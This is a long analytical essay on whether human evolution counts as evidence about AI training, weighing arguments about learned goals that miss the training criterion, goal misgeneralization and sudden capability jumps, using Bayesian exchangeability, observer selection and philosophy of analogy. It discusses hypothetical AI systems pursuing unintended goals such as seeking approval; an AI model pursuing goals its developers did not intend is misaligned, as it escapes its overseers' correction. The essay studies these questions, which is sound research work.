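If a human, a chimpanzee and an octopus were exchangeable, and two of them shared an outcome while the third differed, each would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Most people would expect it to be the octopus, because humans and chimpanzees inherited most of their brains' design from a recent common ancestor.

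Biologists constantly face this problem when they compare species. Standard statistical tests assume that data points are independent, but species with a shared history violate that assumption, as *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods can Provide Important Insights* explains. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* calls this dependence phylogenetic pseudoreplication.

The effective sample size measures how much the dependence costs. It is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. Suppose that each pair among $n$ cases has a correlation of $\rho$, beyond anything that a common rate explains. For estimating their average, the effective number is

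$$n_e=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$, ten cases are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 4.98. The effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, or 5 here, however many cases biologists add.

Real family trees are less regular, since some species are closer relatives than others. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) shows that, even so, adding species cannot raise the effective sample size for estimating an ancestor's trait above some upper bound. On one tree of plants, the effective sample size was about 5.5, and 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information as the whole tree. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, proposes a definition that also covers traits that are pulled toward a fixed value rather than drifting at random.

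Human drives probably depend on each other even more than species do. One genome builds them all into one brain, and modern technology changed their surroundings at about the same time. If ten misfiring drives had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.8 independent cases. With $\pi=0.5$ and the two-type example's uniform priors, a forecaster who counted them as ten separate bad outcomes would put the probability of a bad outcome in training at 0.71. Counting them as two would give 0.63, not far above the 0.58 from counting the human species as a single case.

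### Institutions and language models inherit from people

In de Finetti's formula for two types, all the cases are independent once the two rates are fixed. But institutions consist of evolved people. If a charity drifts from its purpose because its managers want status, part of the explanation is an evolved human drive, so the charity is not an independent test of whether optimizers produce the goals they select for.

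Language models have a similar link to evolution, because developers train them on human writing. A model might pick up a liking for approval from that text. An observer would record a miss, since training rewarded predicting the text and not winning approval, but the liking would have come from people.

Suppose a training run has a 50% chance of copying the human outcome, and otherwise its outcome arises separately. In the earlier example, one bad outcome on each side raised $\pi$ from 0.50 to 0.57. With this chance of copying, the same two outcomes raise it only to 0.53, because copying would often have made them agree anyway. If copying were certain, $\pi$ would stay at 0.50.

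Copying has the opposite effect on the forecast for a language model. With $\pi=0.5$ and the human case as the only evidence, it raises the probability of a bad outcome from 0.58 to 0.79. The increase comes from the model's training on human text, not from any similarity between natural selection and gradient descent, so it would not apply to a network that learned a game by playing against itself.

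### The lineage that produced observers

Humans, the one species on the list, are also an unusual sample because they are the ones choosing it. Shulman and Bostrom examine this problem for a different argument from evolution, which holds that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They compare the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in $10^{1000}$ does. Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

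Philosophers disagree about what observers should conclude from this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class. If that class contains only evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence arose, so the fact that it arose here favors neither hypothesis. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. A person who began with equal confidence in both hypotheses would then consider it $10^{1000}$ times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable.

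Evidence from outside our own ancestry avoids much of the problem, since observers could exist without clever crows. Without prior training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Such cases suggest that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. But crows, octopuses and humans share an ancestor that already had a nervous system, and nervous systems evolved only once. Shulman's slides on the same subject list what could still be true: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the last step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

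This selection effect distorts the prediction about AI capabilities more than the other two predictions about AI. The recorded lineage was bound to have reached general intelligence, so we cannot use it to estimate how often an optimizer gets there. It is less clear whether the lineage was also bound to get there suddenly. Sudden gains would be overrepresented only if they produce observers more often than gradual ones do.

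Observer selection is much less of a problem for the prediction that learned goals miss the criterion. People who cared only about spreading their genes could still have studied evolution, so the existence of observers does not favor a mismatch. Their existence does rule out a lineage with no learned goals, because observers plan. Goal misgeneralization falls in between, because a mild failure, such as a taste for too much sugar, leaves plenty of people to notice it, but a species that became clever and then stopped reproducing would leave nobody to record the outcome.

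### Failure or success?

Yudkowsky and Soares count the human case as a failure. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page from their book's supplement, they observe that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would pay to donate. They also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all of the child's DNA with other machinery. They expect that many parents would be delighted, which suggests that parents care about their children and hardly at all about the genes. Soares also imagines someone proposing to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible, an offer that a true fitness maximizer would accept at once.

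*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, counts the same case as a success. Cannell measures success by something like the number of copies of human genes, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. In his view, it doesn't matter that many people have no interest in reproducing, because natural selection tries out many individuals and most of them can fail. He would count only extinction as a failure of alignment.

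Cannell's record is much more exposed to observer selection than Soares's. If success just means that the species survived long enough for someone to ask, observers would find a success whatever the true rate of failure, so finding one should not change the forecast for training. The large population is also partly a selection effect, since a random observer is more likely to belong to a numerous species than to a rare one. Cannell acknowledges the problem and replies that we should at least find the ruins of other species that grew too intelligent to reproduce. A commenter points out that we would find no such ruins if intelligence itself were rare. Only one species is known to have reached that level of intelligence, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence.

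Another objection in the comments is that natural selection does not favor large populations as such. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A spreads through the whole species even if the species dies out as a result, and gene B disappears. The relevant measure is a gene's frequency relative to its rivals. Cannell answers that a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly on this measure, as long as all ten carried it. That is an odd thing to call success, but it is how selection within a species works. By the same measure, people who could raise more children and choose not to are falling short.

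The criterion remains unclear even then. One commenter notes that the history of life so far fits equally well with evolution rewarding copies of DNA molecules or rewarding anything that does DNA's job. If people someday replaced their DNA, they would score zero by the first standard but might score very highly by the second. We can't settle which standard is right by looking up evolution's loss function, as engineers can with the one they used.

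Kaj Sotala goes further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* and denies that fitness was ever the target. He imagines someone who breeds moths to be light. In the starting population, 60 percent of the color genes are a light variant and the rest are a dark one. The breeder lets every light moth breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 egg or sperm cells, every copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies on average and every copy of the dark one leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for lightness. In nature, the favored color can change, as it did for England's peppered moths when factory soot blackened the cities and again when the air cleared.

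On this view, selection gave humans many separate desires, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still have these desires. Limiting family size is not new either. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Sotala concludes that humans still mostly pursue what selection shaped them to pursue, which would make evolution weak evidence that an AI will keep the goals its developers trained into it.

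A commenter on his post accepts that the favored traits keep changing but denies that this spoils the comparison, because the useful behavior also changes in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The Go program AlphaGo might be rewarded early in training for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but not once its opponents learn to defend against it. The commenter adds that a bird breeder's choice of color determines which birds are fit, whereas in the wild, survival and reproduction determine which color spreads.

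Sotala answers that AlphaGo's reward is always for winning, while selection can reverse completely. Bacteria that make a toxin have an advantage until all the survivors are immune, and then making it just wastes energy. But making the toxin is a means to reproduction, as the tactic is a means to winning, so the example fits the reply he is answering at least as well. His better point is that AlphaGo's reward pushed the whole system toward winning, whereas selection gave humans competing motives, only some of which are about children. He accepts the more modest claim that a drive can persist while its consequences change, but rejects the stronger claim that people's behavior has become unrecognizable by the standard that shaped it.

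Much of the disagreement comes from recording different outcomes. If the criterion is the relative frequency of genes, human goals do not match it, as Soares's examples establish well. If the criterion is Sotala's bundle of desires, they come close to matching. Cannell's headcount cannot show whether human goals match the criterion, but it does show that the mismatch has not so far been disastrous by evolution's own standard. Falling birth rates and DNA-free children might change that, but Cannell is right that a forecast of later failure cannot count as an observed outcome. Doctors similarly record patients who are alive at the end of a trial as having survived so far.

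### What changes when the record changes

In the two-type example with uniform priors, a bad human outcome moved the forecast for training from 1/2 to $1/2+\pi/6$. If the human case was a success, Laplace's rule gives 1/3 for a shared rate, and the forecast becomes

$$\pi\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}+(1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{\pi}{6}.$$

At $\pi=0.8$, the probability of a bad outcome in training is 0.63 if evolution failed and 0.37 if it succeeded. The more alike someone thinks evolution and training are, the more it matters whether evolution failed. Cannell and Yudkowsky could agree on $\pi$ and still draw opposite conclusions about training from the same species.

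A forecaster who is unsure how to record the outcome can average the two answers. If they give probability $r$ to the record of failure, the forecast is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+(2r-1)\tfrac{\pi}{6}.$$

At $r=0.5$, evolution has no effect on the forecast, however similar the processes are. At $r=0.75$ and $\pi=0.8$, the forecast is 0.57.

The reversal is less symmetrical for someone who began by giving a 50 percent chance that bad outcomes never happen. At $\pi=0.2$, a human success lowers that person's forecast only from 0.25 to 0.22, whereas a failure raised it to 0.33. The success changes the forecast less because they would expect it if failures were impossible, and it would also be quite likely if failures were merely uncommon.

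These forecasts all have to define a bad outcome the same way for evolution and for training. If humans count as a success because there are eight billion of them, then success means scoring well by the optimizer's criterion. The matching prediction for gradient descent is that trained networks will achieve a low loss. Hardly anyone disputes that, and it leaves open what those networks will pursue. Cannell avoids this problem by comparing evolution to the whole technology economy, with human flourishing as the criterion, but then he is no longer predicting the outcome of a training run.

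## Does judging them similar assume the conclusion?

No data can settle $\pi$, the probability that evolution and training share a rate, so a forecaster has to judge it from what they know about the two processes. Critics suspect that this judgment makes the argument from evolution circular, because a person who judges the processes similar may already have accepted its conclusion.

Judging optimizers similar could assume the conclusion in three ways. The judgement might logically entail the conclusion. It might instead appeal only to people who already believe that some common cause is at work in every optimizer. Or the description might be unfair, since calling evolution and gradient descent optimizers mentions what they share and omits how they differ. These objections weaken the prediction of sudden capability gains much more than the prediction about learned goals.

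### Similarity has no direction

Judging outcomes exchangeable means judging that their order doesn't matter, which leaves open how common each outcome is. A forecaster who is certain that evolution and training share the same rate of bad outcomes will raise their forecast of a bad outcome in training if humans turned out badly and lower it if humans turned out well. The same judgement can support either forecast, depending on the evidence, so it entails neither. The calculation is the same whether the outcome is a learned goal that misses the criterion, a goal that misgeneralizes or a sudden gain in capability.

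Some people rely on stronger premises, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two ways to turn an analogy into a deductive argument. Aristotle's uses a general rule, which here would be that every optimizer, like evolution, produces goals that don't match the criterion it optimizes for. It follows that training will too, but this would follow even if we left evolution out, so anyone who argues this way has assumed the conclusion.

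The other way uses what Davies and Russell call a determination rule, which lists the features that determine an outcome without giving the outcome. Suppose a used car's value to a buyer depends entirely on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Two cars that match on all six have the same value, but the buyer still has to find out what one is worth to price the other. For optimizers, the simplest such rule would be that either all of them produce goals that miss the criterion or none of them does. A forecaster who accepts this and is otherwise undecided puts half of their prior on a rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1. Their probability that training produces such goals starts at 1/2, and learning that human evolution did so raises it to 1.

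The evidence from evolution affects the conclusion of that argument. A forecaster who starts out undecided needs a prior close to this all-or-nothing one to become as confident as Yudkowsky after a single case. But an all-or-nothing rule is hard to believe for at least two of the predictions. Thirst still works in modern conditions while the taste for sugar misfires, so if each drive is a case, evolution has already produced both outcomes. Octopuses and crows come from lineages that have been learning for hundreds of millions of years without a sudden leap, so a rule about leaps would have to be limited to species with general intelligence, and we know of only one such species.

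People usually use an analogy because they lack a determination rule. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and it proved to be an effective painkiller. He had no list of the features that make a drug relieve pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, establishing such a list would have been at least as hard as justifying the analogy.

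### Does the judgement come from knowledge or from ignorance?

Huttegger explains that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in his early work on inductive logic, treated symmetries such as exchangeability as requirements of rationality that apply when people lack knowledge. On this view, someone with no evidence about the order of outcomes should treat every order alike. But for de Finetti, judging outcomes exchangeable draws on knowledge of the situation.

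If we extend Carnap's early view to kinds of optimizer, someone who had never heard of genomes or gradients would have to treat evolution and training alike, and could lose the justification for doing so by studying them. This is odd, because it would make the argument from evolution strongest for the people who knew least. On de Finetti's view, ignorance doesn't justify judging the two similar, so defenders of that judgement need to explain what they know that supports it.

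Huttegger discusses an example about metals that shows what such knowledge can look like. A chemist who has seen osmium and rhodium conduct electricity will expect platinum to conduct it too, because the three metals share significant chemical properties. The chemist must already believe that these properties are related to conductivity, but could believe that before learning whether any of the metals conducts.

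The charge about prior belief is partly right. Anyone who judges evolution and training similar must believe that much the same things determine the outcome in both, but they need not believe that those things lead to a bad outcome.

De Finetti's requirement of consistency doesn't determine which symmetry people should assume. Schwarz's *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* shows how much a symmetry can rule out. Suppose that twenty coin tosses alternate perfectly, starting with heads. Most people would then bet on heads for the next toss. Under exchangeability, they would have to make the same bet after ten heads and ten tails in any order, which seems wrong because the alternation suggests a pattern.

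Schwarz thinks that a rational person keeps several possibilities open, including a chance process, a fixed pattern and a process in which each outcome depends on the one before. He suggests that de Finetti's followers could apply the symmetry after setting the patterned possibilities aside. But setting them aside is itself a claim about the world. For optimizers, the most obvious such possibility is that later outcomes depend on earlier ones, because engineers read about earlier failures, which has no equivalent in evolution.

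### The need for a fact that covers both

Philosophers disagree about what a person must know before an analogy can support a conclusion. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton denies any general principle that things alike in some ways tend to be alike in others. He argues that each analogy depends on a local fact that covers both things being compared, which he calls the fact of analogy.

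Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and they grew until they joined it. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the morning sun while the plains are still dark. The fact of analogy is that the dark patches on the moon are also shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Once Galileo accepted this, he could use geometry to calculate that some of the mountains were as high as four miles. The Earth was only a convenient comparison. Norton remarks that Galileo could just as well have thought of someone turning their head in a room with a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

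Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees about Galileo but argues that many respectable analogies do not work this way. Norton's account fits only when people can identify the fact of analogy, have independent support for it and are not trying to establish it. Bartha's counterexample comes from nineteenth-century physicists who wondered why hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies. Some guessed that atoms behave like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no reason apart from the analogy to believe this idea, which was their conclusion and eventually failed.

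Bartha's conditions make the objection about prior belief more precise, because we can ask, for each prediction, whether there is in fact an analogy and what supports it.

For learned goals, the relevant similarity is plausibly that evolution and gradient descent both score outward behavior, so two goals that lead to the same behavior in every scored case get the same score. This has support from outside biology, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of the maze with red doors. The reasoning isn't circular, because this similarity leaves open which goal the system ends up with. However, evolution is about as dispensable to the reasoning as the Earth was to Galileo's argument.

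Goal misgeneralization requires the same fact, and also that the system keeps its old goal when conditions change. Pope denies that humans illustrate this. Because each person learns afresh in their own surroundings, he regards ancestral and modern people as products of separate training runs, not as one trained system that moved to a new setting. Someone who records the human case as misgeneralization has already rejected his view.

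For sudden gains, the candidate would have to be something like a tendency of optimizers to produce abilities that suddenly become general. Soares's argument that many kinds of training will lead a system to reason well partly supports the generality, but not the suddenness. The main reason to believe in such a tendency is the human case itself. The physicists with their tuning forks are in the same position, and the charge of assuming the conclusion is most serious here.

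### Plausible conclusions and probable ones

Bartha defends weak analogies like the physicists' by adapting a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution. In Bartha's more cautious version, if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have essentially the same solution.

In his review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran illustrates the idea with someone buying a used car. If she is seriously considering a red 2006 Prius, she should also consider a car she knows only to be a red Toyota, because it could turn out to match the Prius in every way she cares about. Once she learns that it differs in a way that matters to her, she can rule it out.

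On this view, an analogy can make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but it can't establish how probable the conclusion is. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. His list of similarities was useless for estimating the probability of life on Mars, but Easwaran describes how such comparisons later guided research. Scientists asked whether Mars had water and an atmosphere, and found that it did billions of years ago. They asked whether the cold ruled out life, and found living things in Antarctic ice and rock. If life began in tide pools, it may matter that the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides.

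Hubinger and colleagues use evolution in roughly this way. All three predictions about AI are plausible in Bartha's sense unless somebody has found a difference critical to the outcome, as Pope claims to have done.

For proponents who want more than plausibility, the problem is that the evidence is old. In the Bayesian account, people change their credences when they learn something, but everyone in this debate has always known that humans use contraception. A forecaster whose opinion of optimizers already reflects this fact cannot count it again. With a shared rate and a uniform prior, counting the human case twice would raise the forecast for training from 2/3 to 3/4 without any new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites van Fraassen's objection that anyone who follows a rule that raises credences in this way will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

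Double counting is probably the most common form of circularity. Someone learns to think about optimizers by reading about evolution, comes to feel that optimizers tend to go wrong, and then cites evolution as support for that feeling. A forecaster can avoid this by letting evolution shape their prior and then not using it again as evidence. Otherwise, they have to work out what they would have believed about training if they had known nothing about the human outcome, which is difficult and is one reason to distrust precise numbers here.

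### Laboratory black holes

Philosophers of physics have had a very similar argument. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation. Nobody can observe it directly, so experimenters have built laboratory systems that obey similar equations. One group used waves on water and reported some of the predicted effects.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm that real black holes radiate. Their case depends on an exact match between the two sets of equations and on further assumptions. Crowther and colleagues replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that this argument assumes its conclusion. Physicists do not know whether the framework behind the prediction describes real black holes, and they cannot find out from an experiment on water.

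*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) argues that if the only complaint against the experiments is that physicists must first give Hawking radiation some chance of existing, the same complaint would count against learning anything from experience. This is right, since a person who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never come to believe it. But physicists still need grounds from outside the laboratory for how strongly the experiments bear on black holes. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) supports the idea that such experiments can confirm something, but finds that the confirmation levels off. Under plausible priors, even an extraordinarily wide range of laboratory systems would not settle whether black holes emit Hawking radiation.

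The thousand imagined planets ran into the same limit, since evidence about evolution alone cannot show whether its rate is linked to training's.

Evolution and training are easier to compare than water and black holes because people can examine both processes and list real similarities, as they can with animals and humans when testing a drug. But people cannot examine the training of systems more capable than any that exist, so the link to those systems again has to come from an argument.

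### "Both are optimizers"

The description might still be biased. John Stuart Mill judged an analogy by weighing known similarities against known differences. If two things agree on nine properties out of ten, he reasoned, the probability that they agree on the next one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no definite number of properties, and that the people who choose which ones to count are hardly impartial, since advocates of an analogy stress similarities and critics stress differences.

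It is easy to list both similarities and differences between optimizers. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase about blindly adjusting inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior contains at least three similarities. A critic can reply that evolution works on a compact genome and gradient descent on billions of separate weights, that evolution acts on a population and gradient descent on a single network, and that organisms die while engineers can copy a network's files. Either side could keep adding to its list, so the ratio of similarities to differences is meaningless.

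Whether a description misleads depends on what people use it to predict. One of Norton's examples of a failed analogy is that whales resemble fish. "Lives in water" is a good description for predicting whether a whale has a streamlined body, but a bad one for predicting whether it has gills.

"Optimizer" is a fairly good description for predicting learned goals, because a wrong goal can go uncorrected when only outward behavior is scored. It is less good for predicting misgeneralization, where a forecaster also needs to know how conditions change and whether the system keeps learning. For sudden gains, it omits the factor Pope considers decisive, which is that humans found a way to pass on knowledge that used to be lost with each generation. A forecaster who treats all three predictions as examples of "what optimizers do" will therefore give the prediction of sudden gains unwarranted support.

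Engineers have a stricter way of handling analogies. When hot gas flows through a tube, it loses momentum to friction and heat to the walls. Friction is easy to measure, from the drop in pressure, and heat loss is hard. Norton describes how engineers infer one from the other with the Reynolds analogy,

$$\frac{f}{8}=St,$$

where $f$ measures the friction and $St$ the rate of heat transfer. They do not ask whether momentum and heat are similar in general. They ask where the equation holds, and measurements show that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody has an equation like this for optimizers, but a forecaster can at least name the outcome they are predicting and the features that they think it depends on.

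### The exploding cars

Pope's dispute with the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is the most detailed exchange about whether the human jump is evidence at all. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope imagines engineers who want to build very reliable cars. Their prototypes cannot yet carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns that more powerful versions will burst into flames, citing cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., that sometimes exploded. The engineers discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

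Pope thinks the engineers can learn essentially nothing from this, because no general factor of "explodeyness" threatens everyone who builds cars. The failure is not even a lesson about management, since the clowns were neither greedy executives cutting corners nor naive optimists who underestimated the problem. Borrowing details from EVO-Inc. could do harm. Engineers who studied its crashes might put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

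Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since people nearly always understand something about why a past case happened and can find some way the new one differs. He also thought EVO-Inc. would be informative after all, because a company that dominated the market and built the best cars in the world while using landmines as hubcaps would be a reason to doubt whether companies notice obvious dangers.

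He then proposed an alternative history in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains in capability, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone in that world would be crazy not to be more relaxed about AI than we are, and that our own history must therefore be evidence for being more worried.

In his reply, Pope takes Soares to think that the human jump was almost certain if some general factor causes such jumps and almost impossible otherwise, which would make the jump very strong evidence for that factor. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way because of how evolution works, so it is not evidence for such a factor.

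He also rejected estimating how similar two processes are and then transferring conclusions in proportion. He recommended building a causal model of each process, using what happened in evolution to update whatever the models share, and checking what this implies for AI. Shared causes may have quite different effects in the two models. For example, more steps with a more powerful optimizer lead to more progress in both. In AI development, this implies that current trends will continue, but in human history it implies an explosion of progress, because culture suddenly put a much faster kind of learning to use.

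Pope called the alternative history nearly impossible. It would contradict almost all of his models of how optimizers gain capabilities, and his expectations for AI would then depend on the models that replaced them.

Mowshowitz conceded in reply that if the human jump really was inevitable given how evolution works, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly. But he thinks most people do not find those mechanisms obvious until they see the result, and that without the example they would think the argument made a giant leap. He also did not find his alternative history so strange, and said he could imagine a novel set in a culture that had always honored people for maximizing their fitness. Another participant replied that being able to write a story does not make it plausible.

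### How much the jump can show

Most of this disagreement comes down to one number. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to a general cause of sudden jumps, and that such a cause would make the human jump certain. Let $q$ be the probability of the human jump if there is no general cause. After the jump, the probability of a general cause is

$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times q}.$$

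At $q=0.05$, close to the view Pope attributes to Soares, this is 0.90. At $q=0.9$, close to Pope's own view, it is 0.32. The table adds some values in between and the probability the forecaster would have given beforehand to a gradual history.

| Probability of the human jump without a general cause | Belief in a general cause after the jump | Earlier probability of a gradual history |
|---|---|---|
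| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

AI might jump even without a general cause, so the probability of a jump in AI is not quite the same as the probability of a general cause. Pope himself thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems contribute to AI research. Suppose a jump in training is certain if there is a general cause and has a 0.2 chance if there isn't. The forecast for training then starts at 0.44 and rises to 0.92 if $q$ is 0.05, but only to 0.46 if $q$ is 0.9.

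The hypothesis that jumps have a general cause favors jumps from the start, unlike the hypothesis of a shared rate, which could be high or low. The human jump therefore supports a general cause unless $q$ is 1. A person who says "the processes are similar" but means "optimizers produce jumps" has given some credence to the conclusion before seeing any evidence. This is legitimate if they state it as a prior, such as 0.3, rather than as a neutral observation about similarity.

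Pope's position also needs a substantive belief. A value of $q$ near 1 depends on his account of the human jump and doesn't follow from declining to compare the two processes. He constructed that account knowing that the jump had occurred, and an explanation made to fit a known result tends to make it look inevitable. Observer selection could also push $q$ toward 1, if only lineages that jump produce anyone to ask the question, but that claim would need defending too.

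The same is true of the blunter view that the two rates are unrelated. Pope remarks that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and the state of North Korea's nuclear weapons program. He is right, but we are confident that this pair is unrelated because we know a good deal about dust and weapons. Someone who knew nothing about either process would have no grounds for setting $\pi$ to exactly 0. If they did so anyway, no amount of later agreement between evolution and training could raise it.

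### Would the opposite outcome have counted?

Mowshowitz's alternative history contains a useful test for both sides. Before citing an outcome as evidence or dismissing it, they can ask whether they would have accepted the opposite outcome as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

The test works because a person's belief before an observation must equal the average of their possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely they thought each result was. At $q=0.9$, the forecaster had a 0.93 chance of ending up at 0.32 and a 0.07 chance of ending up at 0, since a gradual history would have ruled out a cause that makes jumps certain. The weighted average is 0.3, which was the forecaster's initial belief. So if one result would have lowered that belief, the other must raise it at least slightly.

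A commenter on the exchange broke this rule. He said that a world of gradual progress and fitness-loving humans would have greatly strengthened the case for optimism, but that the absence of such a world is no evidence for disaster. Both claims can hold only if he had given that world no chance. If he thought it very unlikely, its absence is weak evidence for disaster. Pope's answer is more consistent, because he regards that world as nearly impossible and so can treat the actual history as nearly uninformative.

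For learned goals, the opposite outcome would be humans who care above all about spreading their genes. Someone who counts contraception as evidence should admit that such humans would have made them more hopeful about AI, and Mowshowitz does. A forecaster fails the test if they cite the human case as a failure but decide, once Cannell persuades them it was a success, that evolution is too different from training to matter. So does a critic who dismisses evolution when the example is contraception but appeals to it when the example is parental love.

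Some evolved drives, such as thirst, have not misgeneralized, so anyone who treats the taste for sugar as evidence has to count thirst as evidence too.

Mowshowitz accuses Pope of applying a double standard, since Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as grounds for optimism. Pope replies that those parallels involve the brain's learning, not evolution, and that the causes brains and AI systems share play similar roles in both. For example, brains learn without gradient descent, so at least one other method must be able to compete with it. This answer is reasonable as long as he decides which parallels are relevant before he sees whether they are encouraging.

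People are not very reliable at judging what they would have concluded if the results had been different, so the test is more convincing when nobody knows the outcome yet. A forecaster who thinks optimizers form one family could pick a kind of optimizer whose results are not yet known, such as a simulated evolution that someone is about to run, and write down beforehand how much each possible result would change their forecast for training.

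## Do the differences matter for the goals a system learns?

Critics of the argument from evolution point to four differences that bear on learned goals. Natural selection acts on genomes that build learners, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behavior. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but language models have concepts of what their trainers want. Modern humans learn from scratch in modern surroundings, rather than being trained in ancestral surroundings and then moved to modern ones. AI developers choose the training data, look at the results and train again.

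A difference can change a forecast in two ways, which people tend to confuse. It can weaken the link between the two rates, which lowers $\pi$, or it can be a reason to expect few bad outcomes from training. In the earlier example with uniform priors, cutting $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the forecast for training from 0.63 to 0.53, and setting $\pi=0$ returns it to its starting value of 0.50. So a critic who shows that evolution is irrelevant removes one reason for worry, but still needs a separate argument that training will go well.

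### Selecting genomes and adjusting weights

Human evolution was a two-level optimization, in which an outer process selects learning systems and each of these then learns by its own inner process. Write $g$ for a genome, $e$ for the surroundings someone grows up in and $L$ for everything that growth and learning do over a lifetime. The resulting mind is

$$w=L(g,e).$$

Natural selection changes which genomes are common without editing $w$, the parameters that produce behavior. Gradient descent edits $w$ because a network's weights produce the output that gets scored.

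Pope thinks this arrangement makes the human mismatch easy to predict. A genome can build a circuit that makes sugar pleasant, and a child then learns to like ice cream by eating it. If that liking reduces the number of grandchildren, nothing corrects it in that person. Even if a genome could specify fitness as a reward, a brain would learn poorly from it, because today's choices take decades to affect the number of one's grandchildren. In a neural network, by contrast, a drive that lowers the score during training gets weaker at the next update, so fewer wrong goals should survive.

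People who stress the similarity sometimes reply that selection and gradient descent are mathematically close. Suppose that a population varies slightly around some point $x$, with small random mutations of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and that each variant leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness $f$. After one round of selection, the population's average has moved by about

$$\sigma^2\,\nabla \ln f(x),$$

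which is a small step in the direction that raises fitness fastest. This is right, but $x$ has to be the thing that mutates. For humans that is the genome, and a lifetime of learning still separates it from the behavior that determines fitness. The calculation therefore doesn't touch the critics' point.

A better reply is that gradient descent has access to a network's goals only through their effect on its score. Like selection, it does not correct a wrong goal that scores as well as the right one. Both processes share this source of error, and evolution's two levels add another.

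Some AI training also has two levels. When companies train a language model on human feedback, they often first train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model resembles an inherited reward circuit, since it shapes what another system learns and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Language models also pick up facts and habits from the prompt they are working on, so one could compare training to evolution and reading a prompt to learning during a lifetime. That comparison is looser, because most of what a language model can do comes from its weights, whereas a person learns most of what they know after birth.

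The processes also become more alike when AI tasks are long. An agent that works for days and gets a single score at the end has a sparse reward, much as an animal does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) cites earlier work finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute for it. Developers who reward milestones because the final result comes too late are also using a substitute, as evolution did by giving animals a taste for sugar.

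The two levels are a good reason to lower $\pi$ and some reason to expect training to produce wrong goals less often, at least where scores are frequent.

### Whether the criterion was available as a goal

Our ancestors couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Soares uses this to argue that the gap between human goals and fitness opened once people became capable, while critics use it to explain the gap away. Selection can only attach reward to things a brain can represent, such as sweetness, a child's face or the respect of other people. No ancestral brain represented inclusive genetic fitness, so no genome could spread by making people want it. It would have been a remarkable coincidence if circuits shaped by food and kin had made people care about fitness as soon as biologists described it.

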